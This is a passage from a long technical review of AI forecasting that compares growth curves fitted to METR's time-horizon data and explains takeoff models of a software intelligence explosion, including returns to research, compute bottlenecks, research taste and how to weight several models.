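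Another of their results suggests how misleading this score can be. They modelled a system's horizon as the product of its base capability and a boost from reasoning, meaning training to work through a problem step by step. When both components grow exponentially, the mean squared error is 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's exponential. But if the reasoning boost is zero, this model becomes METR's exponential, so with the right parameters it could do at least as well. It probably scored worse because the researchers fitted it to the individual task results rather than to minimise error in minutes.

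Ge and colleagues concede most of these points. They call the comparison unfair because the curves were fitted by minimising different errors, and acknowledge that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it. They accept that continued exponential growth is plausible and that data alone can't rule out either view.

Their case for a plateau therefore depends on a theory that capability comes from several technologies multiplied together, each following its own sigmoid. Total growth can then look exponential for as long as new technologies take off while old ones level off. In their fit, base capability passed its inflection in November 2024 and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. Continued exponential growth would then require another breakthrough comparable to reasoning. They call this multiplicative model plausible but say it needs substantial validation. A later version,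 presented at the machine learning conference ICML as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), still claims that the inflection has passed and calls for more rigorous evaluation of forecasts.

Later measurements allow a test of the simple sigmoid. The paper doesn't state a ceiling, but a sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. On the tasks METR used at the time, METR (2026) gives horizons of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. The curve must therefore have been at roughly 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, which implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours.

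| Model | METR published | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The sigmoid paper's sample stops at Codex-Max, although METR had published a figure for Opus 4.5 seven weeks before the paper's date. That figure alone would not have ruled out the sigmoid, because its interval includes the curve's ceiling. The next two figures, for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, are harder to reconcile with the sigmoid. METR measured both models on a newer set of tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If the ceiling rises by the same proportion, it becomes about 5.4 hours, which is just inside the interval for Opus 4.6 but well below the interval that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives for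 Mythos Preview. An inflection in June 2025 is therefore very unlikely.

This test does not rule out the model with two technologies, because its projections diverge from METR's exponential only after July 2026, and METR's series ended with Mythos Preview in May. Other evidence makes an imminent plateau less likely. In the study that found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the following 12 months, according to Infobae, though METR had little confidence in that conclusion. The study does not directly test the model's forecast for time horizons, because it used a benchmark index, which could also exaggerate real improvement.

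METR's original exponential also did poorly. On the newer tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour when it came out in February 2025. Doubling every 207 days would give about three hours by the release of Opus 4.6 almost a year later, but the interval for Opus 4.6 starts at five hours. METR has since estimated doubling times of 131 days for models from 2023 onwards and 89 days for models from 2024 onwards, which give about 6 and 15 hours, both inside the interval. These estimates had an advantage because METR calculated them from data that already included Opus 4.5. The measurement still can't distinguish between two exponentials whose forecasts differ by a factor of 2.5, and an exponential and a gently superexponential curve would differ even less over one year.

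### Predictive scores on held-out data

Adding a parameter never makes the best possible fit worse, so a good fit doesn't show that the parameter is useful. Leave-one-out testing is a fairer check. The analyst removes one observation, fits the model to the others, and records the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the missing observation. Repeating this for every observation and adding the results gives a score called ELPD-LOO (expected log predictive density, leave-one-out):

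ELPD-LOO = Σ ln *p*(observation *i* | all the other observations)

A curve that fits noise in the data does badly on this score. A lead of one point means that a model gave the held-out observations a joint probability e (about 2.7) times as high as its rival did. The lead is an estimate, so analysts compare it with its standard error.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used this score to compare four growth curves on the newer set of tasks. METR's formula represents a task's difficulty only by how long it takes a human. Moss used item-response theory, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Moss estimated the growth of ability over time in the same step.

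The four curves describe ability on a logarithmic scale, so the linear one represents exponential growth in time horizons and the quadratic one faster-than-exponential growth. The power law can bend upward or downward, and the saturating curve levels off. The curves gave very different forecasts, even though their predictive scores differed by at most about 6 points and their predicted probabilities were almost equally accurate.

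| Curve | Mean date for a one-month horizon | Mean date for a 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | almost never reached | almost never reached | – |

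Moss chose 125 years because he associates it with the AI Futures Project's threshold for the Automated Coder (AC). The linear and quadratic dates are 31 months apart, while the 95% interval for the linear curve covers 28 months. Reporting only the linear curve's interval would therefore leave out uncertainty about the choice of curve, which is as large as the uncertainty reported. Every interval is also too narrow, because Moss treated the human times as known exactly.

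The power law can represent growth slower or faster than exponential, and the fitted version was faster. This is some evidence against slower-than-exponential growth that follows a power law, but it doesn't rule out a plateau, since the saturating curve fits about as well.

Six points correspond to a ratio of about 400 to 1 (e^6 ≈ 400), which would nearly settle the question if every observation were independent and the score tested the right prediction. But repeated attempts by one agent at one task are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that all of an agent's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas independent attempts with METR-style success probabilities would agree in about 60%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than eight separate tasks would, and a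 score that counts them all equally exaggerates differences between models.

Leave-one-out testing may also be a poor measure of how well a growth curve predicts future systems, which is what a forecaster wants to know. If the analyst removes one task result, the AI model's other results still determine its ability quite precisely, so the curve hardly affects the prediction. The closest test to real forecasting is to remove all the results of the newest models and predict them from the older ones. However, few frontier models are available for this, and the four curves differ little over the period those models cover.

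A commenter from METR's side noted that Moss's main analysis left out METR's older data, which predate the newer tasks and go back to GPT-2 in 2019. The commenter guessed that the linear curve and a slightly superexponential power law would fit best over the whole period. When Moss refitted all four curves with the older data included, the gap in predictive score shrank to about 3 points, making the curves harder to tell apart. Growth became visibly faster around 2024, and no single smooth curve fits that change well.

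Moss prefers to fit only the data after the kink. His linear curve then has horizons doubling every 4.3 months, compared with about seven months for METR's line, which starts in 2019. A forecaster who thinks the faster pace is temporary has a reason to keep the older data. The starting date is therefore another judgement, and it makes a large difference even when forecasters agree on the curve's shape.

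Moss's other main claim, that METR overstates 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten, fared less well. It depends on the difference between a typical task and a random one. An agent with an 80% chance of success at a task of average difficulty for its length might have a 97% chance at the easier half of tasks of that length and a 35% chance at the harder half, so it would succeed at only 66% of them overall. In Moss's analysis, tasks of equal length varied so much that one standard deviation in difficulty was equivalent to making a task 4.7 times as long. He calculated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for typical tasks but 0.8 minutes for random ones, while METR had reported about 15 minutes.

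The commenters objected that METR fits its curve to results from both easy and hard tasks, so the curve already reflects much of this variation. Moss accepted that he was wrong to say METR measured performance on typical tasks, but wasn't convinced that it measured performance on random ones either. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, and its 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's were so short because Moss had pooled tasks timed with real people and tasks with only estimated lengths, which would make errors in the estimates look like variation in difficulty. Even if Moss's 80% horizons are right, using random tasks instead of typical ones delays a 125-year horizon by 20 months under the linear curve and 10 under the quadratic. Choosing between the two curves moves the 80% date by about three or four years.

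### Bayes factors and the width of the prior

A Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule, extended to hypotheses with unknown parameters. "Growth is superexponential" doesn't give the data a definite probability until somebody specifies how superexponential the growth is. So the analyst calculates the probability of the data for each possible value of the parameter and averages the results, weighted by the prior over that parameter. The Bayes factor is the ratio of these averages for two hypotheses.

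Suppose an analyst adds a curvature term to a straight line on the logarithmic scale, and estimates it at two standard errors above zero. By the usual convention, this is just about statistically significant. The straight-line hypothesis holds that the true curvature is exactly zero. The rival hypothesis gives curvature a normal prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation of *w* standard errors. If the line is right, the estimate comes from a bell curve with variance 1. If the rival is right, the spread of the prior adds to the measurement error, and the variance is 1 + *w*². The Bayes factor in favour of curvature is the ratio of the heights of these two bell curves at the observed estimate, *z*:

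Bayes factor = exp[(*z*²/2) × *w*²/(1 + *w*²)] / √(1 + *w*²)

The exponential reflects how much better a curve can fit, and the square root penalizes spreading the prior over values that turned out to be wrong. The table below shows how the result depends on *w* when *z* = 2. The last column uses the same prior but rules out negative curvature, to represent a forecaster who is sure that growth won't slow.

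| Prior width *w* | Curvature may be positive or negative | Curvature can only be positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 to 1 for curvature | 3.5 to 1 for curvature |
| 10 | 1.4 to 1 for the straight line | 1.4 to 1 for curvature |
| 100 | 13.5 to 1 for the straight line | 6.9 to 1 for the straight line |

The data are the same in every row. An analyst who chooses a very wide prior to seem neutral gives the straight line a large advantage, because most of that prior lies on curvatures that the data contradict. No width produces strong evidence for curvature here. The highest Bayes factor for any normal prior centred on zero is 2.2, at a width of about 1.7.

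The width of the prior affects the estimate of curvature much less than it affects the test for whether there is any. With a width of either 10 or 100, the posterior for curvature is centred about two standard errors above zero and gives a 98% chance that curvature is positive. Both posteriors assume that curvature isn't exactly zero, whereas the Bayes factor compares that assumption with zero curvature. Statisticians call this conflict between estimation and testing the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

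On the same numbers, a comparison of fit always favours the curve, and the best-fitting curve makes the data 7.4 times as probable as the line does. Held-out prediction, measured by ELPD-LOO, favours the curve less, because an unnecessary parameter lowers the score by roughly one point. This leaves the curve about one point ahead.

Analysts therefore need a reason for the width of the prior they choose. Elicitation can supply one if experts can picture the parameter. For example, an expert might be 90% sure that each doubling of the time horizon will take between 85% and 105% as long as the one before. The analyst can convert that range into a prior on curvature and report the Bayes factor for it and for narrower and wider ranges. Readers who disagree with the expert can then see whether a different range would change the result.

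Moss's analysis includes an extreme case of dependence on the prior. He fitted a curve on which the time horizon becomes infinite at a finite date, as it does under the superexponential assumption in *AI 2027*. The posterior for that date barely differed from the prior, so quoting it as a finding would mostly restate the prior. Moss had AI coding tools choose the priors for his models. He considered these priors reasonable but didn't test how much they affected the results.

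### How modelling choices move the data points

All these comparisons take the horizons, or the task results and human times behind them, as given. In March 2026 METR published a note by Alexander Barry on how much the horizons depend on modelling choices. METR had just corrected a mistake in its software, a penalty term that made the success curves too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

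Barry tested the corrected method on Claude Opus 4.6 and got a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. When he changed all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the estimate fell to about nine hours, even though the altered record was strictly better. This happened because the logistic formula makes success on very short tasks almost certain. If an agent occasionally fails one, the fitted curve becomes shallower and crosses 50% at a longer task length. There are few long tasks to constrain that end of the curve.

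Other defensible choices also lowered the estimate. Reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve reduced recent horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model had done especially well on a few public AI research tasks, which Anthropic told METR it had not trained on.

Errors in task length matter too. Barry calculated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks that appear longest probably include some whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Barry's rough correction takes 25 to 40% off Opus 4.6's horizon, though he couldn't exclude a correction of zero. He considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices, but the published interval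 already allows for it.

Most of these changes affect the newest models more than the old ones, so they alter the shape of the growth curve. A fall from 12 hours to 7.2 is about 0.7 of a doubling, or three months of progress at the rate Moss estimated. Lowering only the last point or two on the chart reduces the apparent curvature, so a curvature estimate that was two standard errors above zero might fall below that level.

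The move to the newer tasks in January 2026 had the opposite effect. It lowered the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214. This increased the number of doublings in the 21 months between the two models' releases from four to almost six.

Held-out scores are more useful for choosing how to estimate the horizons than for choosing a growth curve, because there are many tasks to hold out and few AI models. Barry left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted each agent's results on it. The most accurate method gave all agents the same slope, β, which suggests that METR's separate slopes mostly add noise. Nguyen and Fithian kept the shared slope but replaced the assumption that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Their two statistical models predicted results on held-out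 families better than the shared-slope version under all 12 combinations of scoring rule and task weighting they used, although the differences for most individual agents were too uncertain to establish.

Their curve is nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks across that range are about equally hard for AI systems. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. Part of the apparent bend in a growth curve could come from how the difficulty of these tasks varies with length, rather than from a change in the pace of AI progress.

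Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the nearly straight relationship found elsewhere in the data would hold for longer tasks. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, a 125-year horizon is 13 doublings beyond that, and nobody has measured how difficulty for AI rises with human time anywhere in that range.

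## Rival models of takeoff and the judgements that separate them

A growth curve fitted to past scores is of little use for predicting progress after AI takes over AI research, because we have no data from such a period. Early arguments about that period, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's for a fast takeoff and Paul Christiano's for a slow one, were mostly qualitative. Forecasters have since borrowed equations that economists use to describe how research effort turns into better technology. The leading takeoff models share the same basic equation but differ in what they add to it.

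### The feedback loop at the centre of the models

Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much research work a fixed stock of chips can do. When *A* doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, which speeds up further improvement. But ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easiest ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the removal of duplicate text from training data as an example of a gain that developers have already made. If computing power and human staff stay fixed:

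growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^λ × *A*^(−β) = *k* × *A*^(λ−β)

Here *k* is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The other exponent, λ, measures how much extra research better software produces. It is below 1 if AI researchers duplicate each other's work, and can exceed 1 if better software makes them more capable as well as more numerous. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the returns parameter, *r* = λ/β, is greater than 1.

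Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of *A* takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| λ (equal to *r* when β = 1) | Change in length from one doubling to the next | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 35 months |
| 1.05 | 3% shorter | 52 months |
| 1 | none | 60 months |
| 0.95 | 4% longer | 70 months |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 121 months |

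In the top row, *A* becomes infinite after 46 months. In reality some limit would stop its growth first, so a complete model has to include one.

The speed of takeoff changes gradually as *r* passes 1. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take 52 months at *r* = 1.05 and 70 months at *r* = 0.95. The probability that *r* exceeds 1 is therefore less informative about the speed of takeoff than it might seem. Even the exact value of *r* doesn't determine that speed, because the change in pace depends on the difference between λ and β. Setting λ to 0.6 and β to 0.5 also gives an *r* of 1.2, but ten doublings then take 45 months instead of 35.

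### Whether *r* exceeds 1

The takeoff model behind *AI 2027* used values of *r* from 1.56 to 2.77. These came from a guess at how long human researchers alone would need to get from a superhuman coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) relied instead on evidence of how much past research effort had improved AI algorithms. It concluded that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and produce a software intelligence explosion, which is self-sustaining acceleration that needs no additional chips.

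Both estimates assume that AI can already do all AI research, and both treat research labour as a single quantity. Tadepalli objects to the second assumption because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It likewise implies that enough copies of a weak AI system can replace a strong one.

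Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency, the work that AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks it can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually hold everything up. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion requires a return above 1 on both:

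efficiency return = λη/β

capability return = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

A 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. The parameter σ measures how easily extra output on one research task makes up for a shortfall on another.

Tadepalli estimated a capability return of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and an efficiency return of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Monte Carlo runs. The efficiency return was lower in 80% of runs, and published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in 85% of runs in the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress and in none in the slowest fifth. The capability return looks safer, but it depends on METR's time horizons and on an assumption about how common very long research tasks are. It could be wrong if time horizons are a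 poor guide to research ability.

The 49% is the probability that growth would keep accelerating under fixed computing power. With an efficiency return close to 1, many of the runs that count as explosions could accelerate very gradually. The model also leaves out the computing power needed to train new systems and run experiments. That need is the main reason some forecasters doubt that an explosion would happen.

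### How four takeoff models are built

Tom Davidson's 2023 full takeoff model covers the whole economy. Investment buys chips and pays for hardware and software research, which together allow larger training runs. The resulting AI automates more tasks in research and in the production of goods and services, and the extra output funds more investment. According to Coefficient Giving, the funder that published the report, Davidson's best guess is that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20% of them.

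This gap largely determines how long takeoff lasts. Crossing it in three years requires effective compute to grow about 21-fold a year. At that average pace, a hundredfold gap would take 18 months and a millionfold gap four and a half years. Nobody can measure the gap yet, because it depends on what a system that doesn't exist would need.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also links training compute to the share of work that AI can do, but adds a more detailed account of investment. A planner who knows the future divides the economy's output between consumption, chips, research and other capital. Software efficiency, *S*, follows a version of the shared equation:

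growth rate of *S* = θ × *S*^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

In this equation, φ has the same role as β, θ is a constant, and the research input is money instead of a number of AI researchers. Part of the feedback therefore runs through the economy, as automation raises output and output pays for more research. This feedback is slower because chips cost more when their supply expands quickly, chips wear out, and hardware and software efficiency both approach physical limits. Real investors don't know the future, and Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to make them invest less than the planner does.

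Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model a much narrower process. Their model starts when AI has fully automated AI research, holds computing power fixed, and counts only gains from better software. It has four main inputs: the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to software research (*r*), the diminishing returns to adding more researchers in parallel, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. If *r* is well above 1, the distance to those limits largely determines how big the explosion gets.

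Davidson estimated that distance by asking people how far efficiency could improve beyond the human brain's and having others review the answers. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, he accepted that the true uncertainty was far larger than the range in the simulation. A wider range would raise the probability of very large explosions. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

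The AI Futures Model starts earlier, with AI that does only part of the coding, and follows progress through the Automated Coder (AC) and SAR to superintelligence. It separates writing the code for an experiment from deciding which experiment to run. The second skill is called research taste, and includes choosing research directions and learning from results. The model calculates research effort as:

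research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput depends on coding labour and computing power for experiments. Research effort then raises software efficiency through the shared equation, where β represents ideas getting harder to find. Unlike Davidson and Houlden, the AI Futures team lets computing power keep growing during takeoff.

| Model | What AI automates | What slows growth | Main measured inputs | Main judged inputs |
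|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full takeoff model | Tasks throughout the economy, including hardware and software research | The effective compute needed to automate the remaining tasks | Past trends in investment and efficiency | Compute needed for full automation and the 10,000-fold gap |
| GATE | Tasks throughout the economy | Cost of rapid expansion and physical limits | Chip prices and past gains in algorithmic efficiency | Compute needed for full automation and the height of the limits |
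| Davidson and Houlden's model | All AI research, from the start | Diminishing returns and the limits of software | Past returns to software research | Initial speed-up and distance to the limits |
| AI Futures Model | Coding first, then research taste | Computing power for experiments, training time and limits on taste | Capability scores and computing power | Speed at which taste improves and the value of extra coding labour |

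The "measured" column needs some caution because past returns to software research come from a period when people did nearly all the work. A forecaster has to judge whether those returns still apply when AI does the work.

### Whether scarce computing power prevents an explosion

AI systems that do research need computing power both to run and to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, computing power for experiments, computing power for running AI systems and computing power for training as separate possible bottlenecks. Most of the dispute concerns experiments. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers eventually have to test it near frontier scale. More efficient algorithms don't solve this problem if they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and frontier training runs by the same factor,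 because developers then use what they save to train larger frontier models.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips, but if it is below 1, that supply limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. The table assumes the standard constant elasticity of substitution formula, with equal weight on labour and computing power.

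| Elasticity | Research effort after a 1,000-fold increase in labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330-fold | none |
| 1 | 32-fold | none |
| 0.866 | 13-fold | 88-fold |
| 0.5 | almost 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0 | no increase | no increase |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what this means for the feedback loop. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires λ to exceed β, as in the basic equation. If it is 1, only part of λ counts, because labour is only part of research effort. If it is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, which means ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

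One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is based on the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This elasticity is the percentage by which the ratio of chips to staff rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power. It is high when companies can easily replace staff with chips. Across 27 yearly observations, the estimate was 2.58, which makes labour and computing power good substitutes.

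A second version of the analysis counted the near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute it used for training. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

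The two versions gave opposite answers because they used different prices, which moved in opposite directions relative to wages. The price of a given amount of computation fell, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as they would if chips could replace staff. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose because frontier models grew so quickly. Companies that spend a growing share on something as it gets more expensive probably can't replace it easily.

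The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute. A news report put OpenAI's at a third of its training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption. Since the second version also holds training compute fixed, its estimate depends only on how headcount changed with relative wages. Headcount may have responded weakly to wages for unrelated reasons, such as how quickly a young company can recruit, and the headcount figures include staff who do no research.

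An earlier version of the study leaned towards the second specification. If the first had been correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the result so much. This is a reasonable argument against the first specification, but it doesn't show that the second is right, and the later paper doesn't choose between them. A forecaster should take the possibility of a bottleneck seriously but shouldn't use either number as an input.

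Those who expect an explosion despite limited computing power have two main replies. One is that the ceiling may be too high to matter. The AI Futures Model's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of 0.866, which means coding labour alone can't produce unlimited growth. But with the equal weights used in the table, it could still increase research effort 88-fold. The AI Futures team's 90% range for the research speed-up from unlimited coding labour is 2-fold to 201-fold. Computing power would be the main constraint at the bottom of that range but would hardly slow the early part of takeoff at the top.

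The other reply is that better researchers need fewer or smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second version includes a factor for how well researchers extrapolate from small tests. If tests at a thousandth of frontier scale are reliable, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A constant factor doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, but if AI researchers keep getting better at extrapolating, the number of useful experiments can keep rising without more chips. Eth and Davidson also think there are ways around costly experiments and the months it takes to train a system from scratch, though they claim only that these could work.

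### Research taste

In the AI Futures Model, taste in choosing experiments multiplies experiment throughput, so better taste can keep raising research effort after throughput has stopped rising. Extra coders help less and less once a company has too little computing power to run their experiments, but choosing experiments that are twice as informative is as good as running twice as many. The AI Futures team therefore expects taste to drive a software intelligence explosion if there is one. Davidson and Houlden rely more on trends in how efficiently AI can reach a fixed level of performance, and express improvements as a larger number of parallel workers. The AI Futures team considers that an unnatural way to describe an AI that has better ideas.

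Taste is hard to measure, however. The team assumes that human researchers' taste follows a lognormal distribution. In its December 2025 settings, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI's position on this distribution rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute grows by a given factor. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would have about 45 times the median researcher's taste.

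No human is nearly that far above the median, so this relies on the pattern continuing well beyond the human range. The METR author who criticised the model's use of time horizons said he had no idea whether it would. The team's evidence that the pattern holds within the human range came from a survey of 12 people. The model also includes an upper limit on taste.

To find out whether taste alone could sustain an explosion, the team compares how many times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute with β. Lifland's medians in December 2025 were 0.248 for taste and 0.315 for β, which give a taste-only version of *r*:

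taste-only *r* = 0.248/0.315 = 0.79

Each doubling of the speed-up from AI would then take 1.2 times as long as the one before (2^(1/*r* − 1)). In the *AI 2027* takeoff model, it took about 0.7 times as long. The change came mostly from lower estimates of how quickly taste improves. The team based these estimates on how fast AI had moved through the human range on other measures. Uncertainty remained large, and doublings still got faster in 38% of simulations.

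In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues revised these inputs. A forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research suggested that taste was improving faster than they had thought. In preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on tasks whose answers researchers could check. The table repeats the calculation above with each author's August values for taste and Lifland's December values for everything else, including β.

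| Forecaster | Speed at which AI taste improves (model setting) | Taste of top researcher relative to median | Taste-only *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.79 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.91 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 1.13 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 1.19 |

Lifland's doublings get about 7% slower each time, while Kokotajlo's get about 11% faster. Modest disagreements about taste are therefore enough to put two colleagues who use the same equations on opposite sides of the threshold. These figures are not their complete forecasts, since their other inputs may differ too. Better measurements of taste would help, as long as they cover the choice of open-ended research directions, where good decisions are hardest to check.

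### Which takeoff forecasts can be compared

Davidson's original report gives his model's median takeoff as about three years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 3.6 years, from a Monte Carlo analysis that counts only runs in which human-level AI arrives before 2100. Davidson also expected significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. GATE has no single official takeoff forecast because Epoch AI designed it for users to explore their own scenarios. The AI Futures team reports that GATE's median settings give human-level general AI in 2034, but that is an arrival date, not a takeoff length.

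Forethought, which published Davidson and Houlden's work, expresses its forecast as an amount of progress. It gives a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means the recent annual gain from software and computing power together. If software accounts for two-thirds of recent progress, as Greenblatt assumed in his formula for uplift, software alone would need four and a half years of progress at its usual rate to match three years of total progress.

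| Forecast | Takeoff starts when | Takeoff ends when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full takeoff model | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by value | AI can do 100% | Median of 3 to 3.6 years |
| Davidson and Houlden's model | AI can do all AI research | A set amount of progress has occurred | 60% chance of over three years' progress in under a year |
| AI Futures Model with Lifland's inputs, December 2025 | AC arrives | Superintelligence arrives | 26% chance of under one year, 43% of under three |
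| Lifland's all-things-considered forecast, December 2025 | AC arrives | Superintelligence arrives | 30% chance of under one year, 60% of under three |

In the last two rows, superintelligence means AI that surpasses the best humans in virtually all cognitive work, by twice the margin that the best humans have over the median professional. Lifland's final median for takeoff was about two years, compared with about five in the model. He shortened it because the model omits the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

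A single sequence of events could match both that two-year median and Davidson's three years. Suppose AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2027, AC arrives in January 2029, AI can do all cognitive tasks in January 2030, and superintelligence arrives in January 2031. Takeoff then lasts three years by Davidson's definition and two by Lifland's.

Forethought's 60% and Lifland's 30% for takeoff in under a year are compatible because they are probabilities of different events. Forethought starts from full automation of research, while Lifland starts from automation of coding, so his forecast includes the time AI takes to acquire research taste. Forethought's end point is three years' worth of progress, while Lifland's is a level of ability that might take more or less progress to reach. He also allows for growth in computing power. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar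 and MacAskill) distinguishes feedback from better software, better chip technology and greater chip production. A forecast restricted to software can't be checked against a takeoff in which chip production is also growing.

The probabilities of an explosion need the same care, because neither is evidence that the other is too high or too low. Tadepalli's 49% concerns efficiency and capability in a model without experiment costs, while the AI Futures team's 38% concerns research taste alone, in a model where computing power limits experiments.

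The AI Futures authors' forecasts share milestones, which makes them easier to compare with each other, but their adjustments still differ. In August, Halstead capped takeoff at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, chosen at random, to allow for automated chip production. He also gave a 25% chance that unmodelled delays would make takeoff last at least six months. These adjustments cut off both ends of his distribution, so its tails reflect choices made outside the equations.

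In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste, with no further speed-up from automation, put SAR in July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty in the inputs. These forecasts are for dates, and subtracting one median date from another doesn't give the median length of a takeoff. For example, if AC is equally likely to arrive in 2027, 2029 or 2040, and TED-AI follows one, five or one years later respectively, the median dates are 2029 and 2034, five years apart, but the median takeoff lasts one year.

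## Weighing several models into one forecast

A forecaster who finds several models useful but none fully convincing can give each a weight and combine their outputs. This works best for timelines. Takeoff models use different starting and end points, so an average of their results wouldn't describe any particular event. Even with timelines, the weights can affect the combined date as much as the models do, and people who assign weights don't always explain what the weights mean.

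### What a weight means

A weight of 50% might be the probability that a model is true, a rating of how far to trust the model compared with its rivals, or the share that would make the combined forecast most accurate, whether or not the model is true.

If weights are probabilities of truth, the law of total probability gives the rule for using them:

chance of AC by 2030 = Σ (chance that model *k* is true) × (chance of AC by 2030 if model *k* is true)

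Weighting each model by its probability of being true, with the weights adding up to one, requires exactly one of the models to be true. In AI forecasting, none is. The AI Futures Model leaves out the automation of chip design, and GATE assumes a planner who knows the future. Strictly speaking, each model therefore has a probability of zero, and zeros can't be rescaled to add up to one. Replacing "true" with "close enough to true" helps only a little, because two models could both be close enough, or neither could.

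Ratings of trust avoid this problem, but no rule in probability theory requires a forecaster who trusts one model twice as much as another to give it twice the weight in an average. There is a rule for setting weights by predictive accuracy, but applying it requires a record of past forecasts.

### Model averaging and stacking

Statisticians call a problem M-closed if the true model is on the list of candidates, and M-complete if a true model exists but isn't on the list. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) describes M-complete problems as those where people can conceive of the true model but can't write it down or use it. In an M-open problem, nobody can specify the true model at all. AI forecasting is M-open because no one knows what a true model of AI research would contain.

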